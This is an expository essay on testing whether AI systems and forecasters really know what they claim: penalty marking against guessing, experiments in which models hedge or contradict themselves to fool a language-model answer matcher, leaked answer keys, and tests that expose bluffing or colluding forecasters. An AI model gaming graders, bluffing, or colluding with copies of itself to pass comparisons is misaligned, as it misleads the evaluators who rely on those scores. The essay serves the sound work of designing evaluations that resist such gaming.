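An evaluator with an answer key can discourage guessing in a test of a single system by penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions, but most tests of AI systems don't do this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of popular benchmarks in which the vast majority marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

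Kalai and colleagues trace made-up answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but people's birthdays don't. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will invent answers to at least about a fifth of birthday questions, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose models by their scores on benchmarks like these.

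Their remedy, which Kalai and colleagues had already proposed in 2025, is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. A system with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6. Exams for people have long used such deductions. The new part is telling the system the price, so that it can guess when errors are cheap and abstain when they are expensive.

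In a trial with four leading models from 2025, stating the rule changed which methods looked worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have rejected it. Under the stated rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty. Without this method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

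Smaller models seem to respond more to the prompt's wording than to the penalty for errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 questions. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the penalty for an error by nine, changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure on harder benchmarks, where models kept answering as the penalty rose. Reminding them to use their own stated confidence made almost no difference.

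These are failures of the models, and the marking exposed them. All 12 of Moon's versions scored below zero at *t* = 0.75 without the extra line. But a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a system can identify the questions it would get wrong, since one line of instructions can produce it. Training may help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the usual reward for right answers, and their models improved in accuracy and calibration. Teaching one model to follow whatever threshold the user states has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because training on thresholds across the whole range gave the model too noisy a signal.

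### Marking free answers against a key

A system that writes its own answer can't pick an option at random, but something has to decide whether its words match the key. Evaluators often give this job to another language model, called an answer matcher, and a bluffing system might try to confuse it. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried three ways of doing so. They took about 3,400 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, removed the answer options, and had two models answer each question plainly in three or four sentences. The same models then wrote

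- long answers of 10 to 15 sentences,
- vague answers that mentioned several possibilities when the model was unsure,
- contradictory answers, with the right option near the start and a wrong one near the end.

Four fairly small models compared all these answers with the answer key. The tricks mostly lowered the scores. On GPQA Diamond, when the models had to mark each answer right or wrong, hedging changed the mark from wrong to right for at most 9% of answers. When they could give partial credit, hedging raised the score for 13% to 49% of answers, though this counts even the smallest rise. An evaluator who expects bluffing should therefore not give partial credit.

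The results also depend on the matcher. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four, gave far higher marks than the others on GPQA Diamond and occasionally passed every answer in a group. The attacks were fixed instructions that nobody had tuned against a particular matcher, so a system trained against one might fool it more often. Still, a matcher with an answer key has an easier task than a judge that must work out the right answer without one.

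### Leaked answers

Neither penalties nor a careful matcher can detect a system that has seen the answer key. Moon found 86 test questions that overlapped with training data released for the models. Leaving them out changed none of the main conclusions, but Moon could check this only because the developers had published that data. Under penalty marking, a small leak can matter a lot. A system that had memorized 86 answers out of 1,000 and abstained on the rest would score 0.086 points per question, higher than all 12 of Moon's versions, the best of which scored −0.23.

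Developers can also overfit a benchmark without a leak. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so each round of development favors whatever raises the score. The obvious defense is to test systems on new, unpublished questions, but the evaluator must be able to answer them.

### Ignorance and hard questions

An evaluator who can't write an answer key has to wait for outcomes. She can then use a proper scoring rule, but the score still mixes Bob's ignorance with the difficulty of the questions. For example, a forecast of 50% every day scores 0.25 whether the weather was predictable or as random as a coin toss. Penalty marking has the same problem, because a system that abstains on every question scores zero whether the questions were unanswerable or just too hard for that system.

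The part of the score that measures difficulty, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on the forecast. If a second forecaster says *g* on the same days, the expected difference between the two scores is

(*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> − (*g* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>,

and the difficulty of the questions cancels out.

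## How does an informed rival expose a bluffing forecaster?

Suppose Bob is still bluffing, but now has a rival, Carol, who knows the true probabilities. Every morning they announce the chance of rain at the same time, and every evening Alice records the weather. She doesn't know which of them is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that she can find out with a simple test, to whatever precision she wants, in a fixed finite time. She doesn't need any prior knowledge of the weather, or to know what either forecaster would have said if the weather had been different.

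### Multiplying the probabilities

For each forecaster, Alice multiplies together the probabilities he or she gave to each day's actual weather. If Carol says there is a 70% chance of rain, her number for that day is 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. The product is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole record, and Alice picks the forecaster with the larger product. As Feinberg and Stewart (2008) explain in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, this amounts to starting with even odds on the two forecasters, updating the odds as the weather comes in, and choosing the one more likely to know the truth.

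Let *f* be Carol's product so far and *g* be Bob's. Bob's likelihood ratio against Carol is *R* = *g*/*f*, which starts at 1. If the true chance of rain today is *p*, Carol says *p*. If Bob says *q*, rain multiplies *R* by *q*/*p* and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). On average, *R* is therefore multiplied by

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

(If Carol is certain of the weather, one of the two terms drops out and the average can be below 1.) So Bob can't expect to gain on Carol, whatever he forecasts. The calculation uses only today's chance of rain given everything that has happened so far, so it holds in any climate. It also holds if Bob chooses his forecasts at random or copies Carol's from yesterday. The expected value of *R* is therefore at most 1 on every day of the test.

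This limits Bob's chance of getting far ahead. Suppose Alice stops the test as soon as *R* reaches 20. Stopping early can't raise the expected value of *R* above 1, because no day raises it on average. If *R* reaches 20 with probability *P*, those cases alone contribute at least 20 × *P* to the expected value, so *P* is at most 1/20. Bob therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever leading Carol by 20 to 1, even if the test goes on forever. Similarly, a gambler who enters a fair casino with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, whatever system he plays.

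### How long it takes

Carol is now safe from a large defeat, but Alice also wants her to win. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day and Bob always says 50%. A rainy day multiplies Carol's lead by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, and the average gain per day is

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082.

A lead of 100 to 1 is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), so Carol needs about 56 days on average to build it.

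Luck matters a lot at first. After ten days Carol is ahead only if it has rained on at least seven of them, and there is a 35% chance that it hasn't. Bob's chance of being ahead falls to about 5% after 56 days and about 2% after 100. If Alice picks the leader after a week or two, she will often pick Bob. If she waits until somebody leads by 20 to 1, her chance of picking him is at most 5%, however long that takes.

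If Bob says 68% instead of 50%, Carol gains only about 0.0009 nats a day, and a lead of 100 to 1 takes about 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. But Bob is then nearly right, and his expected Brier score is worse than Carol's by only 0.0004, compared with 0.04 when he says 50%. When the gap between the forecasts is small, making it ten times smaller makes the test roughly a hundred times longer, but it also matters less which forecaster Alice follows.

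The calibration test would also have caught Bob saying 50% in a place where it rains on 70% of days. A rival is more useful against a bluffing forecaster who is calibrated. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and only Carol knows which days are which. Bob says 50% every day and passes the calibration test. Carol's lead grows by a factor of 1.8 when the likelier weather occurs, which is nine days in ten, and shrinks to a fifth of its size otherwise. She gains 0.37 nats a day on average, so she leads by 100 to 1 after about 13 days.

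Comparison also works when nobody can forecast well. If every day is a fair coin toss and Bob says 60%, he falls behind Carol by 100 to 1 in about 226 days on average.

### A limit on disagreement

Bob might try to survive by departing from Carol's forecasts only now and then. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that for any precision Alice chooses, there is a fixed number of days, *K*, such that Bob is unlikely to pass unless his forecasts are that close to the truth on all but *K* days. *K* doesn't depend on the climate, on Bob's strategy or on how long the test lasts. Their proof relies on a 1992 theorem by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine about how quickly quantities such as *R* shrink. Fudenberg and Levine had used it to study how players build reputations in repeated games.

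A simpler argument, which uses the square root of *R*, gives an explicit number. If the true chance of rain is *p* and Bob says *q*, the weather multiplies √*R* on average by

√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

This is 1 if the forecasts agree and at most √(1 − *d*<sup>2</sup>) if they differ by *d*. Every disagreement therefore lowers √*R* on average, and agreement never lets Bob recover the loss. Together with the casino argument, this means that, with at least 95% probability, Bob is permanently behind once the two have differed by at least *d* on 6/*d*<sup>2</sup> days, which don't have to be consecutive. That is 150 days for differences of 20 percentage points and 600 days for differences of ten points.

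### Why the minimax argument fails

When Bob took the test alone, he could pass because he had a good reply to every mixed strategy of Nature.

Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin every night to decide whether the next day's chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. If Bob is the only forecaster, he can say 50% every day and Alice has no grounds for complaint, because the coin toss produces the same distribution of weather as a plain 50% chance of rain. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's terms, any mixed strategy of Nature (a random choice among distributions) reduces to a pure one (a single distribution), so Nature can't randomize in any meaningful sense.

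Carol changes this because she knows how the coin landed. She forecasts 90% or 10%, while Bob can still do no better than 50%. Even if he knows Nature's strategy perfectly, he has no good reply to it, so the first step of the minimax argument fails. Al-Najjar and Weinstein write that an expert who knows the realized distribution "eliminates the reducibility of Nature's compound lotteries".

Bob will probably trail Carol even if he varies his forecasts. Given what Bob knows, every day is a fair coin toss, so a forecaster who always said 50% would be an informed rival. By the casino argument, Bob has at most a 5% chance of ever getting 20 times ahead of that forecaster. After 50 days, Carol is more than 20 times ahead of the same forecaster with about 99.9% probability. So Bob trails Carol after 50 days with more than 94% probability, whatever his strategy.

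That figure is an average over all the ways Nature's coin could land, so Bob does at least as badly as the average for at least one sequence of tosses. Each sequence defines an ordinary climate with a known chance of rain for each day. Therefore, for every bluffing strategy, there is a climate in which it very probably loses to an informed rival.

Bob and Carol must announce their forecasts at the same time for this to work. If Bob heard Carol's forecast first, he could repeat it every day, and no comparison could distinguish them.

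### Checking calibration against a rival's forecasts

The likelihood test always favors one forecaster unless the products are equal. In Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test, Alice judges each forecaster separately, so she can reject both. She sorts the days by the pair of forecasts she heard and checks how often it rained for each pair. If one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. If such disagreements go on forever, at least one of the two must fail.

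Suppose Bob forecasts a 40% chance of rain on each of 300 days and it rains on 120 of them, so he passes the ordinary calibration test. Alice then splits those days according to what Carol forecast.

| Bob's forecast | Carol's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 40% | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 40% | either | 300 | 120 | 40% |

Carol is right in both groups, and Bob is 30 percentage points off in both. Alice can use Carol's forecasts to split the days into these groups. Without them, she would have needed to know something about the weather to find the same split.

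In the exact version, the forecasters announce ranges instead of single numbers. Feinberg and Stewart divide the scale from 0 to 1 into at least five equal ranges. Each day's announcements form a pair, with one range from each forecaster. A forecaster passes if, for every pair that comes up infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days settles within the range that forecaster announced. Neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so forecasters who announce them can both pass if the frequency settles exactly there. Feinberg and Stewart therefore call forecasts "close" if their ranges are the same or adjacent.

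By their Proposition 1, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, as Carol does, passes with probability one, whatever the others do. This follows almost directly from Dawid's theorem that an informed forecaster remains calibrated on any days that Alice selects before seeing their weather. The theorem also covers days selected using Bob's forecasts, because he makes them before the weather arrives.

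Under Proposition 2, if an informed forecaster is also taking the test, Bob fails with probability one in all but a "category one" set of possible climates, whatever strategy he uses, random or not. Carol is sure to pass, so for Bob to pass as well, his forecasts must be close to hers on all but finitely many days. Otherwise some pair of incompatible ranges would keep coming up forever. If Bob always had at least some fixed chance of disagreeing with Carol again within a limited time, however the earlier days turned out, he would disagree with her infinitely often, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will keep rolling sixes. So if Bob has any chance of passing, there must be some point in the record after which he will very probably stay close to the truth forever. For any given strategy, this is possible only in a category one set of climates.

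"Few" here means that the climates form a category one set, which is one that can be put together from a countable number of *nowhere dense* sets. As Feinberg and Stewart explain, if a set of climates is nowhere dense, then for any climate in the set and any period, some climate outside the set gives exactly the same probabilities to everything that can happen in that period. So even someone who knew all the probabilities for the first million days could not conclude that the climate belonged to the set.

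To see why this applies to Bob, suppose his forecasts stay close to the truth in some climate. Feinberg and Stewart leave that climate unchanged until a distant day and then reverse it. From then on, rain is certain on days when its chance would have been below 50%, and impossible on all others. Bob's forecasts can't reliably be close to the truth in both climates. He succeeds only if the climate happens to keep following his strategy indefinitely.

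As with the tests of complete theories, Alice can't use this notion of size to work out how likely Bob is to fail. Feinberg and Stewart answer that there is no uniform way to spread probability over all possible climates, and so no natural alternative measure of whether a set is small. That is a fair defense of their choice, but it is of little use to an evaluator who has a definite idea of which climates are plausible.

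Feinberg and Stewart also prove that, without a rival, a forecaster who doesn't randomize passes the ordinary calibration test only on a category one set of weather sequences. Foster and Vohra showed that he can pass on every sequence if he randomizes. With an informed rival, Proposition 2 applies even if he randomizes.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's limit on disagreement under the likelihood test is the same for all climates and strategies, while cross-calibration exposes Bob in a finite time that may depend on both. But their theorem guarantees only that each bluffing strategy loses in some climate. Feinberg and Stewart show that under cross-calibration each one loses in most climates, in the topological sense.

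### What a fair comparison must look like

Alice could compare forecasters in many other ways, such as by their Brier scores or by how often each was on the right side of 50%. Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask which comparisons satisfy some basic requirements, and find that essentially only one does. After each day, their test gives a number between 0 and 1, which is Alice's confidence that the first forecaster is better than the second. A value of 0.5 means that the two are equally good, though both could be bad.

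Let *f*(*A*) and *g*(*A*) be the probabilities that the two forecasters give to an event *A*, and let ε be any number below one half. The three requirements are:

- *Anonymity.* If the forecasters swap names, the confidence changes from *T* to 1 − *T*.
- *No errors.* If *A* contains only records on which the confidence settles below ε, then *f*(*A*) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × *g*(*A*).
- *Reasonableness.* If *g*(*A*) is positive and *f*(*A*) < ε/(1 − ε) × *g*(*A*), then the second forecaster must give a positive probability to *A* happening and the confidence settling below ε.

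With ε = 0.1, ε/(1 − ε) is one ninth. Under the second requirement, Alice's confidence in the first forecaster can then settle below 10% only on records to which he gave at most a ninth of the probability his rival gave. If he is informed, the chance that her confidence settles that low is at most one in nine, because his rival's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The third requirement rules out a test that never takes sides.

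The test that meets all three requirements is

*T* = *f*/(*f* + *g*),

where *f* and *g* are the two products from the likelihood test. If Carol leads Bob by 100 to 1, Alice's confidence in her is 100/101, or about 99%.

In outline, the proof that no other test meets the requirements considers two ways a test could disagree with the formula. Suppose another test settles below 20% on some records where the formula settles above 20%. On those records *f* is more than a quarter of *g*, so the test violates the second requirement. If instead the test settles above 20% where the formula settles below, *f* is less than a quarter of *g*. The test then violates the third requirement, under which it must settle below 20% on at least some of those records. The same argument works for every other percentage below 50, and anonymity covers the remaining percentages. The test is only "essentially" unique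 because another test may approach the same final value more slowly, or differ on records that both forecasters consider impossible.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove a version of the limit on disagreement for their test. With high probability, either the uninformed forecaster's predictions have been close to the informed one's on all but a fixed number of days, or the confidence in the informed forecaster ends up near 1. In the second case, the confidence would stay close to its value on the day Alice stops, so she loses little by stopping.

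Neither of the earlier tests meets all the requirements. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% on the first day and 100% on every day after that. Carol forecasts exactly that, while Bob forecasts 100% every day. If it rains on the first day, Bob's product is 1 and Carol's is 0.5, and nothing later can change either number. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test then ranks Bob as the better forecaster on every later day, although Carol is the informed one. The formula reacts less strongly to Bob's one lucky day, giving Carol a confidence of one third.

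Cross-calibration makes no such mistake, but it ignores evidence that a sensible test should use. In *On Comparison Of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky turn it into a comparison by ranking a forecaster who passes above one who fails, and calling every other result inconclusive. This comparison is free of errors but not reasonable, because it disregards any finite number of days. For example, if Bob calls rain impossible on the first day, it rains, and he agrees with Carol from then on, the test can't separate them. Under the likelihood formula, Bob's product would fall to zero on the first day and stay there.

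One may want to forgive early mistakes that fall short of this, since a forecaster with a good model may still need data to adjust it. *On Comparison Of Experts* gives a test that forgives them. The test picks a winner only if the likelihood ratio grows without limit, and is otherwise inconclusive. A poor start multiplies the ratio by a fixed number, so it doesn't affect whether the ratio later grows without limit. But Alice would have to watch forever to be sure of the verdict.

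### Why no test always ranks the informed forecaster higher

Kavaler and Smorodinsky call a test *ideal* if it is certain to identify the correct forecaster whenever the two disagree about the probabilities. They prove that no such test exists. The example in which Bob always says 100% shows why. If Bob is right, it will rain every day, so an ideal test must choose him when that happens. If Carol is right, there is still a 50% chance that it will rain every day. If it does, Alice sees the same weather and forecasts, so she chooses Bob again, this time wrongly.

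Bob and Carol disagree about only one day, and one day of rain is compatible with both of their forecasts. More generally, Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that an ideal test for a given group of forecasters exists exactly when any two of them who disagree do so completely in the long run, meaning that there is some set of weather records that one is certain contains the true record and the other is certain does not.

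Two forecasters satisfy this condition if each gives the same chance of rain every day but their numbers differ. If one always says 70% and the other always says 68%, the first is certain that the long-run frequency of rain will be 70%, and the second is certain that it won't. An ideal test can separate them, though it may take thousands of days. Two forecasters don't satisfy the condition if they disagree on only ten days and neither calls anything impossible, so any test of them that makes no errors must sometimes be inconclusive.

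### When only one choice has a visible outcome

All these tests work because one day's weather is evidence about both forecasts. A decision often gives evidence about only one option. If a doctor prescribes one drug and a colleague recommends another, the patient takes only one of them, and nobody learns what the other drug would have done.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can still tell who is better informed. In each round, a decision-maker chooses one of several options and an adviser recommends one. The observer sees both choices, but sees the outcome only of the option the decision-maker took. Either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows, plus something that would lead to better decisions, and each cares only about being picked as the better informed. The observer scores each round using the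 two choices and the visible outcome, then picks a winner by the average score.

If both forecasters choose at the same time, there is a scoring rule that identifies the better-informed one in the long run, even if the options change from round to round. No scoring rule can do this in general if one forecaster sees the other's choice before choosing, even if the same decision problem repeats forever. The order matters partly because a choice can reveal what the forecaster knows.

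Babichenko finds an exception when the decision is whether to accept or reject a risky project and rejecting it has a known result. In that case, a scoring rule can work if the adviser goes first, but not if the decision-maker does. The main example is a government and its opposition, where the opposition usually responds to what the government has already decided.

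## When does comparison fail even though outcomes are known?

Carol could expose Bob because she knew the true probabilities, he had to give his forecast before hearing hers, and each day's weather was evidence about both of them. Alice can often arrange the timing, but she has less control over whether anyone she tests is informed. In some tasks, she also never learns how one of the two answers would have turned out.

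### Two bluffing forecasters

Suppose Dave takes Carol's place and knows as little as Bob. The chance of rain is 80% every day, Bob always says 50%, and Dave always says 30%. Bob gains about 0.34 nats a day on average, so he leads by 100 to 1 after about two weeks. The likelihood test correctly ranks Bob above Dave, but Bob is still off by 30 percentage points, and his lead could easily make Alice think he knows the climate. Feinberg and Stewart point out that the test of Al-Najjar and Weinstein has no power against forecasters who all bluff, because it only compares them with each other.

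Cross-calibration checks how often it rained for each pair of forecasts. It can at least reject both forecasters, unless the frequency settles exactly on an endpoint that their ranges share. Feinberg and Stewart add a strict version in which the ranges don't overlap, so that a frequency of exactly 20% falls in "20 to 40%" but not in "0 to 20%". Bob and Dave can then both pass only if they announce the same range on all but finitely many days.

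Under their Proposition 4, two bluffing forecasters almost never pass together. Whatever strategies they use, the weather sequences on which any two have some chance of both passing form a category one set, which is small in the topological sense. So in all but a small set of climates, at most one bluffing forecaster passes and the rest fail with probability one.

The proof relies on how hard it is to agree forever without coordinating. If Bob and Dave choose between two ranges by separate coin tosses, they disagree on about half the days, and the chance that they agree ten days in a row is 1 in 1,024. To agree on all but finitely many days, both must eventually make forecasts that are almost completely determined by the weather so far. They are then following a method without randomness, which passes even the ordinary calibration test only on a small set of sequences.

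If Alice tested five bluffing forecasters separately for calibration, all five could pass. Under the strict test, at least four fail in most climates. The fifth can pass if he knows the others' strategies, because he can then treat their forecasts as part of the test. This turns it into a calibration test of a single forecaster, which he can pass on every sequence. So when four fail and one passes, Alice can't conclude that the one who passed is informed.

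Under the strict test, an informed forecaster who tells the truth is also no longer guaranteed to pass. In Feinberg and Stewart's example, the chance of rain is always slightly below the boundary between two ranges and approaches it over time. With five ranges, it might be 19.3% on day 5 and 19.995% on day 10. Carol correctly announces "0 to 20%" every day, but she fails because the long-run frequency is exactly 20%, which belongs to the next range. Few real climates are likely to fall so exactly on a boundary.

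### Shared random choices

Proposition 4 assumes that the bluffing forecasters make their random choices independently. They may know each other's strategies and see all past forecasts, but they can't share the random draws behind today's forecasts.

Bob and Dave would pass easily if they could share random draws. They could agree to use one calibrated method, such as the balancing method, with the same draws, and they would then make the same forecast every day. Sorting the days by pairs of forecasts would give Alice the same groups as sorting them by Bob's forecasts alone, so cross-calibration would be no harder to pass than the ordinary calibration test. In Feinberg and Stewart's words, the two "could act as one and manipulate the test". The record of past forecasts is a poor substitute for shared draws, because to put a fresh random choice into the record, one of them would have to make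 a forecast that the other couldn't predict, and they would risk disagreeing.

The same weakness affects many other comparisons. Suppose a test passes an informed forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other forecaster says. If Bob and Dave knew Nature's mixed strategy, they could both announce the probabilities it implies. Each would then pass with probability at least 1 − ε, so both would pass with probability at least 1 − 2ε. By the minimax argument, under similar technical conditions to before, a single random method of choosing a joint forecast will pass them both with nearly that probability on every sequence. The argument fails against Carol because she won't take part in a joint forecast. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) extended their work on manipulable tests to comparisons in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, which Barreras and Riascos cite as a counterweight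 to the favorable results.

Two AI systems could make the same choices without agreeing to, for example if both were copies of one model running with the same random seed. Systems from different developers may also make similar errors, but how similar would have to be measured. Feinberg and Stewart suggest that forecasters who can collude may not want to, but leave open whether a tester could reward them for breaking with the others.

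### Copying a rival and beating it

If a forecaster hears his rival's forecasts first and they are miscalibrated, he can correct them and beat her without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*, because he beats her Brier score by the amount of her calibration error.

When Carol announces a forecast, Bob looks up the earlier days on which she announced the same number and says the percentage of those days when it rained. If she says 70% and it has rained on 40% of her earlier 70% days, he says 40%.

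Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day's weather, and Carol has a private sign that shows her how it landed. But she is too cautious, and gives a 75% chance of rain before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. (Foster and Hart use the same two forecasts in an example where rainy and dry days alternate.) Her Brier score is 0.25² = 0.0625. Bob says 50% the first time he hears each of her two forecasts. After that he knows that 75% has always preceded rain and 25% a dry day, so he says 100% or 0% and is always right. After 100 days his score is about 0.005. He also wins the likelihood test. Once each kind of weather has occurred, his product stays at 0.25, while Carol's falls by a quarter every day, so after ten days he leads by more than 4 to 1.

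Carol doesn't state the true probabilities here, so she isn't strictly an informed forecaster, and the theorems' guarantees for informed forecasters don't apply to her. Still, Alice picks Bob even though Carol has all the knowledge in the contest.

Foster and Hart prove that the method works on any sequence of weather and forecasts. It brings Bob's score close to Carol's refinement, the part of her Brier score that measures how well she sorts the days. If Carol uses *m* different numbers, then after *T* days

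Bob's Brier score ≤ Carol's refinement + *m*(ln *T* + 1)/*T*.

If Carol forecasts in multiples of 10%, *m* is 11 and the last term is at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. Bob may therefore need a long record to benefit from a small error in her calibration. This method can't bring his score below her refinement, so if she is perfectly calibrated, he can only approach her score.

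Hearing several rivals is even better for a copier. He can sort the days by the combination of forecasts he hears, which sorts them at least as well as any one rival does. If the rivals know different things, he can finish ahead of all of them, even if each is perfectly calibrated. But he has more to learn, since three rivals with 11 possible forecasts each can produce 1,331 combinations. He can also use announcements that aren't numbers. If Carol says only that it will be "a nice day", Bob can record how often it rains after she says so.

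Alice might try to correct for Carol's caution by ignoring calibration and comparing only refinement. That doesn't help against Bob, who sorted the days just as Carol did. It also lets a forecaster get a perfect refinement score by never giving the same number twice, because each of his groups then contains a single day.

Alice can stop this kind of copying by collecting both forecasts before revealing either. In the coin-toss climate, Bob then has no useful information and can do no better than forecasting 50%. His Brier score is 0.25, four times Carol's, and after ten days she leads by 58 to 1 on the likelihood test. The forecasts only need to stay secret until both forecasters have submitted them. Feinberg and Stewart let forecasters see each other's past predictions, and an informed forecaster still exposes a rival who is bluffing.

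### When only the chosen action has a visible result

Timing matters even more when Alice sees the result of only one of the two choices. This happens in Babichenko's contest between a decision-maker and an adviser, where only the decision-maker's choice takes effect. An evaluator who carries out only one of two AI systems' plans is in much the same position.

Even when both agents behave honestly, their behavior may not show who knows more. Suppose in every round the decision-maker can reject a project, which always gives a result of 2, or accept it, which gives either 1 or 3. Accepting is better when the chance of a 3 is above 50%, and both agents honestly choose what they think is best. Babichenko describes two situations that look the same to Alice. Each row of the table covers a third of the rounds.

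| What Alice sees | Chance of a 3 if the adviser knows more | Chance of a 3 if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose to reject | 0% | 40% |
| Decision-maker rejects, adviser says accept | 80% | 40% |
| Both choose to accept | 80% | 80% |

When they disagree, the adviser is right in the first situation and the decision-maker is right in the second. But Alice never learns what the project would have paid, because the decision-maker has rejected it. She sees results only in the last row, where the chances are the same.

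Alice can find out who knows more if both agents care only about winning her test and choose at the same time. With two options, Babichenko's test adds the result, which is always positive, to a running score if the agents chose the same option and subtracts it if they chose different ones. With *n* options, it subtracts the result divided by *n* − 1 when the choices differ. The decision-maker wins if the long-run average is zero or more, and the adviser wins if it is negative.

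Suppose one option gives 3 and the other gives 1, and a coin toss decides which is which in every round. If only the adviser knows the result, he can win by always recommending the worse option. The score then falls by 3 when the decision-maker picks the better option, because they disagree, and rises by 1 when she picks the worse one, because they agree. She can't tell the options apart, so the score falls by 1 per round on average. If only the decision-maker knows the result, she can pick at random, which keeps the average score at zero whatever the adviser says, and she wins because ties go to her.

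Babichenko proves that this test works in general, and that it also works with a fixed number of rounds, *T*, if Alice allows for bad luck by letting the decision-maker win with any total above −*T*<sup>3/4</sup>. The chance of a wrong verdict then shrinks quickly as *T* grows.

### The price of identifying the better agent

The adviser in the coin-toss example wins by giving bad advice. The test can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose both agents know that one option gives 99 and the other gives 1. If the decision-maker usually took the 99, the adviser would recommend the other option and she would lose heavily. To be safe, she has to take the better option only 1% of the time. The average score is then zero whatever the adviser recommends:

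- 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 if he recommends the better option,
- −0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 0 if he recommends the worse one.

The average result is 1.98, when 99 was there for the taking. Tossing a coin would have given 50.

A better-designed score can reduce the damage, but only partly. Babichenko proves that with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could achieve by choosing what she thinks best. Half is a very low standard, since choosing at random already achieves it.

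The test has to penalize a decision-maker who can't tell which option is better, so her safest way of choosing must depend on which one is. If picking one option outright were ever safest, it would still be safest under slightly different beliefs, and Babichenko shows that it would eventually still be safest after the other option had become better. That would violate the requirement, so she has to keep randomizing even when she knows exactly which option is best.

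The result covers only tests that score every round by the same rule, so Alice can avoid the conflict by treating rounds differently. She could run the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. In all other rounds, she gives the decision-maker a reason to get good results by promising that, with a small probability ε, she will ignore the test and make the decision-maker's chance of winning depend on those results. She then picks the better-informed agent with probability at least 1 − ε, and in the long run the test lowers average results by almost nothing. But she may have to wait a long time for a verdict.

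### Reacting to the other agent's choice

If one agent sees the other's choice before choosing, the matching test is useless, because the second agent can win without knowing anything. An adviser who goes second can always disagree, and a decision-maker who goes second can always agree. No other scoring test works in general either, even with only two options.

Much of Babichenko's proof resembles the minimax argument about a single forecaster. In it, Nature chooses the results to hurt the agent who goes second. For any score that could work, this agent must be able to secure an average of exactly zero without any information, after each relevant choice by the first agent. Ties therefore can't go to the second agent, or he would win even if he knew nothing. The rest of the proof shows that giving ties to the first agent also fails, because Alice never sees the results of the options not taken.

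The exception is the choice between accepting and rejecting a risky project when the adviser goes first. Alice gives no points if the decision-maker rejects the project. If the decision-maker accepts it, the score is the payoff from doing the opposite of the advice minus the payoff from following it. The decision-maker wins if the average score is above zero, and the adviser wins otherwise. If the adviser is better informed, he gives his best advice and the decision-maker can't expect a positive score. A better-informed decision-maker can accept whenever she knows the advice is wrong and reject otherwise.

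This strategy can lead the decision-maker to accept a bad project and reject a good one. Suppose rejecting gives 2 and the adviser recommends a project that she knows will give 1. She accepts it, because he loses a point for the bad result. If she knows the project will give 3, she rejects it, because she would lose a point by accepting.

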